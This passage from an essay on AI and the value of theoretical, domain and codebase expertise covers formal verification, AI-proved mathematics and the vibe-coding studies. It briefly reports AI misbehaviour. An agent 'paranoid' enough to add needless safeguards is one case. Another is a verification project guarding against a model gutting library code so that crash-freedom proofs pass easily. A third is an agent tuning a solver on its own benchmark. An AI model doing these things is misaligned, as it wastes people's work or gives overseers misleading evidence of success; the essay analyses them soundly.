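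Goedecke recommends looking instead for tasks that models haven't improved at and that are hard for them to improve at in principle. One example is work that requires deep familiarity with a codebase. He rarely sees agents make simple logic errors any more. He does see errors of ignorance, such as rewriting a module that already exists or changing the wrong system because the agent doesn't know which one the company treats as standard. He also sees errors of paranoia, such as three layers of checks on a value that never changes once set, or an elaborate mechanism to avoid data that is ten milliseconds out of date. A smart engineer might make the same errors in the first week of a job. Catching them takes familiarity with the system and the confidence to reject a pointless safeguard even when the agent defends it persuasively.

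Goedecke thinks a second agent won't catch them. A copy of the same model makes the same assumptions, and a different model is missing the same context. Training also teaches reviewing models to find something to complain about, so a loop of writer and critic keeps adding needless safeguards. Heumann's reviewer instead accepted too much, but it also lacked independent knowledge of what was right.

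His other candidate is technical communication. Developers can train a model on coding problems that a computer grades, but nobody can grade good writing automatically, and ordinary readers who grade it reward prose that impresses for a paragraph. AI companies have also put capability first. Goedecke suspects that the strange style of recent models comes from their compressed internal reasoning. Turning their writing into plain English requires understanding the technical problem as well as writing well.

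The argument about familiarity is stronger than the one about writing, which rests on a few years of models and on companies' current priorities. A company could weaken the argument about writing by paying good editors to grade, though Goedecke sees obstacles to that. Both arguments come from one engineer's experience, and one item has already dropped off his list this year.

### When agents read everything and take notes

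An agent can read every file in a codebase and keep notes between tasks, which should help with errors of ignorance. If it searches properly, it will find the module it was about to duplicate, and its notes can record which system is the standard one. This helps less with the ten milliseconds, because code rarely shows whether a business can accept slightly old data. Somebody has to know that and write it down, after which every agent in the firm can use it.

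Heumann's project is again the best first-hand evidence. A model's working text has to fit in a context window of limited size, and Heumann found that agents lost focus as it filled, moving to a new function before finishing the last or closing tasks without checking them properly. The software condensed the text when the window was 90 percent full by default, and Heumann lowered that threshold to 42 percent. The agents also tracked progress outside the model, with one entry per source file, and an hourly reminder made them reread a document of goals and rules. Heumann says the reminder worked really well to the end of the project.

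So agents with notes can stay on course for months, which larger context windows alone probably would not have achieved. But Heumann set up the notes during the first month, when the code was coming out wrong. The notes kept the agents on task but couldn't establish what counted as correct. Heumann also spent a lot of time refining the document, repeatedly noticing what the agents got wrong and putting it into words.

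Knowledge of a particular codebase is a third kind of expertise, separate from theory and domain knowledge. It covers where things are, why earlier programmers did them that way, and which risks are safe to take. Usually only one employer can use it, so it does more to protect a worker's job than to raise their market wage, and students can't learn it in advance. It can also lose its value suddenly if the firm replaces the program, and agents have made Naur's remedy of starting again much easier. Engineers gain this knowledge mostly by working on the code, so someone who hands over all the coding may stop acquiring it.

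### How to tell whether the work separates

An agent can take over the coding in a particular job to the extent that a person who can't see the code could check the result against written criteria for success. To that extent, implementation can be separated from understanding.

Without understanding the code, anyone can check a program that finds duplicate employees by planting a few duplicates and seeing whether it finds them. A program that calculates wages can also be checked this way if someone who knows payroll law works out the right pay by hand for enough awkward cases. It is harder to show that two people writing to a database at once can't corrupt it, because the failure may appear once in a million runs, but a formal specification can state the requirement exactly.

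The written goal has to include everything the person wants. Heumann's half-wrong game, for example, would have passed a test that checked only whether it loaded maps. In the night-shift premium example, a payroll clerk can check this month's payslips without opening the program, but it takes someone who knows the code to judge whether the change will get in the way of next year's change.

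## Specifications and proofs: what a verified design asks of a person

Formal verification is the strictest way to accept a program without reading its code. Somebody writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program meets it. For decades the proofs took so much expert time that few projects attempted them. AI models can now write them, so people could settle and verify the design and leave the implementation to machines.

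### From a requirement to an accepted proof

Suppose the payroll firm wants a program that sorts its employees' weekly hours from lowest to highest. The requirement in ordinary words is to put the list in order. A person or a model then translates it into a formal language such as Lean or Rocq, in which every term has an exact meaning. A natural first attempt is:

for every input, and for all positions i < j in the output, output[i] ≤ output[j].

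Next, a model writes a program and a proof. A simple sorting program takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into its place among those already sorted. The proof works by induction. An empty list is in order. If the list so far is in order, inserting the next number just before the first larger one, or at the end if none is larger, keeps it in order. The final list is therefore in order however long the input was, whereas a test would cover only the lists that somebody tried.

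Finally, a proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic. The checker is a fairly small program, and it applies the same rules no matter who wrote the proof. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this suits language models very well, because when a model invents a false step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

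The specification above is incomplete. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list also meets it, because an empty list has no two positions that could be out of order. The checker would correctly accept the proof. The specification must also require the output to be a rearrangement of the input, with each value appearing the same number of times in both. Requiring only that both lists contain the same values isn't enough. If three people worked 38, 40 and 40 hours, a program could return 38 and 40, leaving out one person's hours.

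Finding these holes takes the habit of asking how little a program could do and still satisfy the statement. People pick up that habit from courses in logic and algorithms, and it requires no knowledge of wages.

### A correct proof of the wrong overtime rule

Under US federal law, most hourly workers must get at least one and a half times their regular rate for hours beyond 40 in a week, and employers generally can't average the hours over two weeks. Suppose a payroll specification instead gives time and a half for hours beyond 80 in a two-week pay period. An employee on $20 an hour works 50 hours in the first week and 30 in the second. A program that meets this specification pays 80 × $20 = $1,600, but the law requires 40 × $20 + 10 × $30 + 30 × $20 = $1,700.

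A model can write this program and prove that it pays exactly what the specification requires for every possible timesheet. The checker will accept the proof, but the firm will still underpay its staff because the specification is wrong. In *The proof is in the spec*, an article for the verification company Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write that "a valid proof of the wrong property is still the wrong result."

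Looking for the laziest program doesn't reveal this mistake, because the 80-hour rule is consistent and no trivial program satisfies it. American hospitals may even use a similar rule. They can agree with their staff to count overtime over 14 days, provided they also pay it for hours beyond eight in a day. Somebody has to know that this employer isn't a hospital. The federal rule is public, so a model reviewing the specification might well catch the mistake. It couldn't catch a missing clause from the firm's own union agreement unless somebody gave it the agreement.

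Besides the specification, a person has to trust the checker and the formal description of the programming language or processor that the proof relies on, which may differ from the real one. In one project, ten AI agents built a version of the zlib compression software in Lean and proved it correct. *Who Watches the Watchers*, a blog post by kirancodes, describes a buffer overflow (a write past the end of a block of memory) in Lean's runtime, the supporting code beneath every Lean program. The proof had assumed that the runtime was correct.

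### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification start-up, announced the largest test so far of whether models can do this work on ordinary software. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

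The project got around the problem of specifications by reusing tests. All the libraries are in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs vast numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. For this purpose, the libraries already had fuzz harnesses, small test programs that take a string of bytes and pass it to the library. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project turned each harness into a theorem. Software compiled the library and its harness into a single program, with extra checks that turn an illegal memory access into a crash. It combined this program with Theorem's formal description of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor, to generate the statement that the program finishes normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude wrote a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's checker accepted or rejected it.

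The proofs cover 239 harnesses and apply only to single-threaded programs. The 64-megabyte limit is a setting that the project could raise by redoing the proofs. Some harnesses test for more than crashes, for instance that compressing a file and then decompressing it gives back the original, and their proofs cover those properties too.

When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the statement for the patched version. Because a program that quits immediately never crashes, a model could have made the proof easy by removing most of what the library did. The project therefore penalised patches, gave credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged every patch for people to audit. Claude found hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to reach. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для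 формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, mentions a vulnerability in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, and says the proofs total about 180 million lines.

The new project is usually compared with seL4, the core of an operating system, which took about two person-years to write and twenty to verify. The seL4 proof shows that about 8,700 lines of C do exactly what a detailed specification requires, while most of the new proofs show only that a program doesn't crash. Tolmach and Klaus point out that seL4 needed years of expert work on the specification before any proof meant anything. The new project saved effort partly because proofs now take much less effort and partly because most of what it proved was easier. Claude also proved one harder property, that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard for the format, according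 to OpenNET. In that case, a standards body had already defined correct behavior.

### Whose expertise the project used

The people behind the project knew a great deal of theory. VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship* describes the start-up's co-founder Jason Gross as an expert in programming language theory who had already put verified code into large-scale use. Somebody had to describe a processor and an operating system in formal logic, and to anticipate how a model might cheat. The project drew on knowledge of XML or image formats only through existing harnesses.

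Fifteen people signed the announcement, and their theoretical work served 123 libraries. Their description of RISC-V can be reused for the next library too. Theory of this kind is clearly valuable, but the project suggests that a few people can supply a lot of it, which weakens the premise that demand for such people will grow. That growth would have to come from the harder specifications that the project avoided.

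Proof writing used to take up most of the experts' time, but the skill already looks much less scarce. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a verification expert found an earlier version of Claude Code surprisingly good at proofs, but still had to guide it as a project manager would. Paraskevopoulou's *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* reports a substantial proof about a compiler, with no proof code written by a person. Experts' work still contributed, because Paraskevopoulou gave the model a template, a closely related proof that human experts had spent several months on.

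### What the library proofs left out

Lim and colleagues, whose research group has worked on fuzzing for a decade, think that harnesses make poor specifications because a harness usually calls a library in one fixed way. Their example is a small library that reads data in chunks. A program opens a 64-byte stream, reads 40 bytes, then tries to read 40 more. Only 24 are left, but the library compares the request with the total size of the stream instead of with what remains, so it reads 16 bytes past the end. The harness reads only once, so a proof that it never crashes is valid even though the library has this bug.

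They examined 29 of the libraries and found that the harnesses called an average of 22 percent of the functions that each library offers to other programs. For cJSON, a library for reading a common data format, the figure was 6.5 percent. These figures exaggerate the gap somewhat, since one public function can run a lot of internal code. But coverage doesn't measure the order of calls, so even a harness that calls every function could miss the bug in the example.

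To fix this, they had agents write better harnesses. One agent read a library's code and documentation to work out the rules for using it, for example that a program may read only from a stream it has opened. Other agents translated the rules into temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events, and into a harness that can make any legal sequence of calls. Average coverage rose to 89 percent. Proving the absence of crashes is harder with these harnesses because the proof must cover sequences of any length. Lim and colleagues have published the harnesses as proof challenges for others.

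The researchers checked the harnesses against the documentation, found that light inspection was enough, and never had to rewrite one. They left out two cryptographic libraries, OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, because each has more than 2,000 functions and a harness for them would be too big for anyone to review properly. Agents wrote the specifications, and the work was limited by how much the people could approve.

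### How good machine-written specifications are

Benchmarks seem to show that models are bad at writing specifications. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 164 short programming problems for which experts had spent several person-weeks writing specifications. One problem asks for a list with only every third element sorted. A full specification requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input, every third element to be in order, and the other elements to stay in place. A specification passed if it accepted outputs known to be correct and rejected ten wrong ones produced by deliberately broken programs. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28 percent of the problems, and the weakest, DeepSeek-V3.1, on about 1 percent.

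This is weaker evidence for human specifiers than it looks. The test counted a specification as accepting an output only if a model could prove that it did, and models often failed to prove this even when the specification was correct. With the experts' own specifications, the best model completed the proofs for only 50 of the 164, or 30 percent. Gemini's own specifications scored 46. Because the ceiling is that low, the test is a poor measure of the gap between models and experts. Its newest models also date from late 2025.

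Tolmach and Klaus collect several other studies of whether a specification is faithful, meaning that it has the same meaning as its source. One team asked Claude to specify how etcd, a database that runs on several computers, keeps its copies in agreement using a method called Raft. Claude returned essentially the specification in the appendix to the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Across leading models, specifications in that study scored nearly 100 percent for grammar but about 46 percent for agreement with the code. In another study, 89.5 percent of an agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements compiled, but only 60.5 percent were faithful.

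The etcd case is discouraging for anyone who plans to make a living from theoretical knowledge. Claude knew the textbook method but missed the peculiarities of one particular system. It lacked local knowledge, as in Goedecke's examples of errors of ignorance from ordinary codebases.

Models also make errors that a logician would spot. One study tested systems that translate mathematics into Lean on a deliberately wrong step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45). One system's translation made x a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows logically from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. All the specially trained systems made silent corrections of this kind, and those best at translating correct statements did so most.

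Seeing the code before writing the specification can also lead a model astray. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested models that were given a written requirement and a program that was sometimes wrong. When the program was wrong, its mistake might mislead the models, or they might write a specification too weak to be useful. Better prompting didn't eliminate the problem. Given a payroll program with the 80-hour rule, such a model could easily write that rule into the specification and then prove that the program obeys it.

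Using models to review specifications helps, but not enough. In a study of Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, Tolmach and Klaus report that model judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that the conditions models wrote for the results of functions caught one in eight real bugs collected from Java projects. These failure rates will probably fall, since GPT-4's conditions were much better than GPT-3.5's and both models are now old.

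Sometimes nobody has to write the specification. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes software that takes a program in Rocq and generates the statement that any correct translation into Lean must satisfy. As with the rebuilt video games, the original determines what counts as correct. The same is true of many business jobs, such as moving an old system to a new language without changing what it does. Those jobs will probably offer little work to people who hope to earn a living writing specifications.

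### Checking a specification against what somebody meant

Better models won't remove every gap between a specification and what the customer wanted because, as *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) explains, a model has only the user's description to go on. If the description leaves out something the user wants, comparing it with the specification can't reveal the omission. In the overtime example, a manager who forgets to mention the union agreement gets a specification that matches the request perfectly.

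The manager can still answer a model's questions, or review examples the model generates to show what the specification implies. Someone who has run a payroll for years might not be able to read Rocq, but would probably object to seeing 50 hours in one week and 30 in the next paid as $1,600. *FlowCheck* (2026) takes a similar approach for people who build web applications by instructing an AI. It replaces formal logic with a simpler language for what users do and see on the screen and where their information goes. The user can read and edit the rules inside the application, and ordinary software checks whether the program follows them, without using a model.

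Tools like this let a person with domain knowledge check a specification without much theory. They don't help a logician in the same way, because a logician with a good tool still doesn't know how overtime works at this firm. Part of the logician's job is also easy to automate. Deliberately broken programs, like those Yang and colleagues used, can mechanically reveal that a specification is too weak, at least where a correct program exists to break. So catching the error in the sorting example, which takes theory, is probably easier to automate than catching the error in the union agreement.

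### When people can stop reading the code

Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and would choose such code over a human programmer's. The best evidence for this view comes from Signal, the encrypted messaging app. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report in *AlphaProof Code* that Google DeepMind's agents proved central security properties of Signal's code without changing it, including forward secrecy, which keeps old messages safe if an attacker later steals a key. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, but people need to read only the specifications and processor description they rest on, which total about 26,000 lines.

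Those 26,000 lines are still a long read, and only someone who knows both cryptography and formal logic can judge them. An agent wrote the specifications with human guidance. *Prover Is the Judge* (Vaughan 2026) describes a similar division of work in a project where agents produced security software. The human supervisor wrote no code or proofs, and only set the direction and reviewed specifications. The software still had to pass published test cases and work with existing programs such as OpenSSL.

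Cryptography suits this way of working because its community has spent decades agreeing on definitions. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) compares a database to a car's engine, whose job engineers can state exactly, and a user interface to its seat, for which there are guidelines and tastes but no formula. Keles argues that for software close to its users, engineers can state some correctness properties but no uniform notion of correctness. Keles is optimistic about verification but thinks people should name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

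Python is among the most widely used programming languages, yet it has no precise written specification. Its manual covers normal use, and in practice Python is whatever its main implementation, CPython, does. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had Claude translate CPython into Lean function by function and test every translation against the original on tens of thousands of inputs. So far a second agent has approved 4,071 functions, about 16 percent of CPython. The work has also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of which concern faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

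People agree that a crash is a bug, but when Python does something odd in a case the manual doesn't mention, somebody has to decide whether that is a mistake or how the language works. Many existing programs may depend on the answer. Neither logic nor a larger model can settle the question, because there is no right answer until the people in charge of Python decide.

Most software has unwritten rules of this kind, and models can infer some of them. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using models to find logic bugs, which break a program's implicit rules without necessarily causing a crash. The simplest methods worked best. A model can guess that a payslip should never be negative, but it is less likely to guess that this firm rounds overtime up to the quarter hour because of a promise to its drivers.

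Rules also change, and specifications have to change with them. *libshrincs* (2026), on a C cryptographic library with a machine-checked security proof, notes that the library's two proofs share a specification and that changing it may mean repairing both. The developer used models for the proofs but had not yet tested whether open-weight models, which anyone can run, could maintain them. A payroll specification would need similar repairs whenever a tax threshold moved or the firm signed a new agreement. An agent could redo the proof overnight, once somebody had noticed the change and worked out which employees it covered.

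## Algorithms and mathematics as human skills

Noticing that a union agreement has changed doesn't require knowledge of algorithms or mathematics. Firms will pay people for theory only where people supply it better or more cheaply than models do. This is the fourth premise of the popular argument.

People use theory to produce results, to choose questions and to understand answers well enough to use them. For example, an employer with 200,000 staff may want to find anyone who is on the payroll twice. Someone who knows theory can find a method, such as sorting, that avoids comparing all 20 billion pairs of records. They can also see that the firm could ask for the cheapest legal way to fill its shifts, a kind of problem that mathematicians know how to solve. And they know that sorting puts duplicates side by side only if the records match, so it will miss a person listed as both "Ann Lee"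 and "Lee, Ann".

### Students who built apps without seeing code

The best evidence that theory helps people who work with AI comes from a Zurich experiment reported in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026). The experiment tested 100 university students on vibe coding, which means building software by describing it to a model and trying out the result, without reading the code. All the students had taken an introductory computer science course and had programmed with a language model before.

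Under a time limit, each student copied one small graphical app, added features to another and built a toy app whose labels deliberately gave no clue to its purpose. The students explored working samples but got no written descriptions, because they could have pasted those into the prompt. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the code, which the students could not see. One researcher scored each feature without knowing whose app it was. In the same session, the students took a 12-question computer science test and a general reasoning test, and wrote a short essay explaining a technical concept to a non-expert.

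Computer science scores correlated with success at r = .39 and accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in it. Essay scores correlated at r = .29 and accounted for about 8 percent. A student one standard deviation above average in computer science would be expected to score about 0.52 on the apps, on a scale from 0 to 1, against an average of 0.45. If the scores follow a bell curve, the student who is better at computer science builds the better apps in about 63 percent of random pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance.

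The correlations could arise because clever students do well on everything. After controlling for the reasoning test, the correlation for computer science fell to .28 but remained statistically significant, while the one for writing fell to .19 and narrowly missed significance. The reasoning test was short and not very reliable, so some of the .28 may still reflect general ability. Practice with AI doesn't explain the computer science correlation, because students who used language models more frequently scored no better in computer science and did worse on the apps.

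The experiment is limited evidence for the value of algorithms and mathematics. The computer science test covered definitions, working out what code does and filling in missing code, which is closer to introductory programming than to theory. The experts who proposed the tasks were told to avoid advanced algorithms and keep the mathematics at school level. One part of the meal planner needed a simple algorithm to add up costs and calories and compare them with limits. For that part, the correlation with computer science scores was .32, slightly lower than for the apps as a whole. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that computer science courses teach students to break a problem into parts, or give them vocabulary for better prompts, but a correlation can't show that the courses caused the difference.

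The effect may be larger elsewhere. Everyone in the sample had studied some computer science, so they probably differed less than the general population does, and professionals can also use their knowledge to read and edit the code. On the other hand, Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and newer models are better at guessing what a vague request means. The students were given sample apps to reproduce and Claude built them, so the students only had to describe each app and notice where the result differed. The experiment therefore mostly tests understanding answers, and hardly tests producing results or choosing questions.

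### Results that models now produce

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture concerns a function whose zeros, the inputs at which it equals zero, determine how the prime numbers are distributed. It holds that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one line. Claude tried 650 ideas without success. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2 percent of those zeros lie on the line, up from the 41.6 percent mathematicians had reached after decades of work. Apart from setting the task, Sumner mostly sent messages like "keep going".

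The expert behind the full proof was Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who announced it on 20 November. As a student, Alpöge had planned to attack the problem decades later, and had tried to learn every tool that seemed likely to matter. In October, Alpöge and Claude were working on a simplified version in which two very different ideas fitted together. Alpöge steered towards a setting where the same combination might work for the real problem. Claude then did most of the technical work, including making a decisive choice about the length of a chain of constructions at the center of the argument. Alpöge admits having little mastery of that area of mathematics, and published the proof as computer-checked code before fully understanding it.

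Alpöge's knowledge therefore mattered most in deciding where to look. Sumner gave no such direction and still got a new theorem, though a much smaller one. Two cases can't show how much Alpöge's direction helped, especially since the models may have differed.

OpenAI has said less about the human role in its own results. On 24 November it released papers on linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan when the goal and all the limits are simple sums. Filling a week of shifts as cheaply as possible, with nobody working more than 40 hours, is roughly this kind of problem. The permitted plans form a many-sided shape, and if there is a best plan, at least one is at a corner. The widely used simplex method moves along the edges from corner to corner, so it matters how far apart the corners can be.

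Warren Hirsch proposed in 1957 that on a shape with n sides in d dimensions, no two corners are more than n − d edges apart. A cube has six sides in three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a shape that breaks this limit by about 5 percent. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture, that the distance never exceeds some fixed polynomial in n and d, such as n²d, remained open until OpenAI's model disproved it. The model also found a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, an efficient method whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't grow when the numbers in the problem have more digits. According to *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026), the company hasn't disclosed what it asked the model or how far researchers steered it.

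OpenAI did describe the division of work for an earlier set of ten open problems, in a statement that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. An internal version of the model found the solutions, and people then prepared the manuscripts with its help. Finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's public prices, or $200 each. Competition will probably push prices down further. On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof of a conjecture about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s, and OpenAI released its own proof later that day, as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

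Few engineers work on famous conjectures, so tests of more ordinary theory are more relevant to students. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, Baek (2026) asked models to design methods for solving business problems, such as how much stock to order when demand is uncertain. Designing such methods used to be specialist work. In the harder version of the test, the model received only a description of the type of problem and the rough range of the numbers. It had to return an algorithm, which Baek then ran on cases the model hadn't seen. With a single untuned prompt, the best model matched or beat the best existing method on almost every case.

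Physicists have tested AI on calculation in the same way. For *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from experts across theoretical physics. Many adapt a calculation from a recent paper, for example by moving it from five dimensions to four. Supervisors give such exercises to new graduate students. A world expert would typically need up to a day for a problem in their own specialty, and no single physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right at an average cost of under $3.

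When a model's answer to a physics question doesn't match the official one, the question or the official answer is often at fault. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) audited 98 answers that a benchmark of expert-written questions had marked wrong, and attributed 86 to errors in the benchmark, 4 to the grading software and 8 to the model. In another set of 50 expert-written questions, on the physics of materials, 30 had errors.

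Models still make mistakes in physics. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark based on physics research, compared 209 pairs of answers that models gave with and without tools such as a calculator or code. Tools cut calculation errors from 123 to 67, but conceptual errors rose from 70 to 75. The models tested were weaker than GPT-6 Astra, so this is better evidence of which errors are slow to disappear than of how many remain.

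These results are bad news for anyone who hopes to sell solutions to well-defined theoretical problems. Chandra and colleagues point out that physics teaching and exams, from school competitions to doctoral qualifying exams, center on solving such problems. Most algorithms courses also center on them, with exams that set clear problems for students to solve.

### Who chose the questions

People had posed all of the famous problems. The mathematician Gil Kalai ran open online collaborations on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in 2010 and on the sunflower conjecture in 2015 and 2016. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI's model settled both. When Alpöge used Claude to disprove another old conjecture in July, the announcement thanked a friend for asking about it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical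 Idea*.

This doesn't show that models are bad at choosing questions. AI companies have a reason to aim at well-known problems, since solving them attracts attention. Mathematicians have also accumulated precisely stated open questions over centuries, so nobody needed a model to think of new ones. Claude did choose a question of sorts in the experiment with Sumner, who asked for a proof of the whole hypothesis and got a theorem about the share of zeros.

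Physics is more informative, because fewer of its important questions are already well-defined problems. Chandra and colleagues describe the work as building a theory of some part of the world, asking the right questions of it, turning those questions into calculations and then doing the calculations. Their test covers only the calculations. They note that AI agents are already excellent at these but haven't yet produced a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, and they conclude that the field still needs human experts.

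Their own problems show how much work comes before the calculation. One expert asked for the rate at which axions, hypothetical particles, turn into light inside a solid. Before a computer could grade the answer, the organizers had to specify how the material responds to electric fields and give values for its refractive index, the axion's speed and the strength of the interaction. Even then, two of the 50 prompts left a convention unspecified, so more than one answer was acceptable.

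Business problems are more like physics in this respect. In Baek's experiment, the model received inventory problems that were already well specified. In a real warehouse, somebody has to decide whether a customer who finds an empty shelf will come back tomorrow, because the answer changes which mathematical problem the firm has. A person who knows the theory knows to ask the warehouse manager, who knows the answer. A model might well ask too, but Baek's experiment didn't test that. Experiments in which models choose between research proposals are more direct evidence on this than any proof.

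*Bicycles for the Mind* calls the ability to choose questions opportunity judgement, and in its economic model this ability becomes more valuable as tools improve. So if people keep an advantage at choosing questions, that advantage should become more valuable as solutions get easier to produce. The evidence from mathematics and physics is compatible with such an advantage but doesn't establish it, and theory is only one part of choosing questions well.

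### Understanding an answer well enough to use it

The conjecture that Alpöge and Claude disproved in July, the Jacobian conjecture, shows how far checking an answer can be from understanding it. It concerns maps that send each point to another point using only polynomials. Calculus gives a number, the Jacobian determinant, for how much a map stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if that number is the same everywhere and isn't zero, another polynomial map can undo the first. Writing u for 1 + xy, the counterexample sends (x, y, z) to

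( u³z + u(1 + 3u)y², y + 3xu²z + 3x(1 + 3u)y², 2x − 3x²y − x³z ).

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. The map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to three places. Anyone who can multiply fractions can check those three points, and a first-year student can check the determinant. Neither check explains why such a map exists or where to look for others.

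Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, published his ChatGPT conversation about the counterexample. In *LLMs reward expertise*, Goedecke (2026) uses it to argue that the most important prompting skill is expertise in the subject. Tao's messages are short and respond to the gist of an answer. When something looks wrong, Tao remarks, for instance, that the argument is more complicated than hoped, rather than contradicting the model. Tao makes several of the leaps in reasoning and almost never follows the model's suggestions for what to do next. The model also replies more concisely to Tao than to Goedecke, who attributes this to the expertise Tao's messages signal.

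Goedecke says he couldn't get as far as Tao did even with unlimited use of the same model, and that copying Tao's style wouldn't help, because Tao has to understand the mathematics to pick out the useful idea from a long reply. He thinks the information is already in the model and the person is the bottleneck. This is one conversation by an exceptional mathematician, with no comparison. Sumner also shows that a person who doesn't know the mathematics can get a new theorem out of a model. But Sumner wanted a result, which a computer can check, while Tao already had the result and was trying to understand it, and only he could tell when he had.

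The case also favors theory over other expertise less than it first appears to, because mathematics is Tao's own field and his theoretical knowledge is also his domain knowledge. Applying the lesson to software, Goedecke says he would rather be familiar with a particular codebase than have a deep general understanding of software systems.

Linear programming offers an example closer to ordinary work. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* why it would be a mistake to replace a firm's scheduling software, which a manager might reasonably consider after hearing that the simplex method can't be fast. The smallest shape in OpenAI's construction has about 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions. More importantly, practical software doesn't move strictly from corner to corner. One of its tricks is to alter the limits slightly, and Huiberts's research had already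 proved that a version of the simplex method with this trick always finishes in polynomial time. Together, that proof and the disproof show that the trick helps.

It took a specialist to see this, but now that Huiberts has written it down, anyone can read it, and any manager can get it by asking a model. Huiberts even got the figure for the number of dimensions from an AI. Everyone can use the same good explanation, so the work may be valuable without employing many people.

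Specialists are also useful for catching misleading claims about AI-written work. In *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, Huiberts discusses popso, an AI-written program for linear problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of drivers on a shift. Its creator, Marcin Polkowski, advertised that it already solved more problems than two established programs, HiGHS and SCIP. Huiberts points out that the agent had tuned popso on the same problems used for the comparison, so the results are not evidence of how it performs on new ones. Someone from a competing product also found that parts of the code came from HiGHS and SCIP. By contrast, Huiberts describes colleagues who used AI on problems within their own expertise. They wrote papers that would have counted as good a year earlier, though they reported too little about how they had used the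 AI.

Mathematicians still have much to understand about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran four separate computer checks on the proof's 17 million lines, and all passed within a day of the announcement. Rubinstein has also been writing a guide for human readers. The second draft is 265 pages long and traces the hypothesis back to thirteen statements in classical terms, none of which it fully proves. Claude, Codex and Gemini are helping to write the guide, so AI models are already doing part of the explaining too.

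It is unclear how much of the work of understanding a model's answers requires someone with a theoretical education. The Zurich experiment suggests that some technical education helps people direct a model on small tasks, and Tao's conversation suggests that extensive education helps on hard tasks. Neither measures what a typical graduate adds to a firm that could also ask the model to explain its answers.

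### The questions furthest from existing knowledge

Some economists expect people to move to harder problems as AI takes over the easier ones. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) works out when that would happen. It models questions as points on a line, with one question whose answer everybody knows. The known answer helps less with questions at a greater distance d from that point.

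Routine workers, such as software developers who implement known algorithms for familiar kinds of problem, apply existing knowledge. Their answers are worth 1 − d/q, which falls to zero at distance q. Geniuses work out new answers at a cost that grows with distance, so their answers are worth 1 − ηd², where a lower η (eta) means a more efficient genius. AI geniuses have their own η_AI, which by assumption is never lower than the human η. Human geniuses are few, while the supply of AI geniuses is unlimited.

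Suppose q = 0.25, η = 1 and η_AI = 2, so that AI is half as efficient as the best people.

| Distance from known answer | Routine worker | AI genius | Human genius | Human advantage over AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

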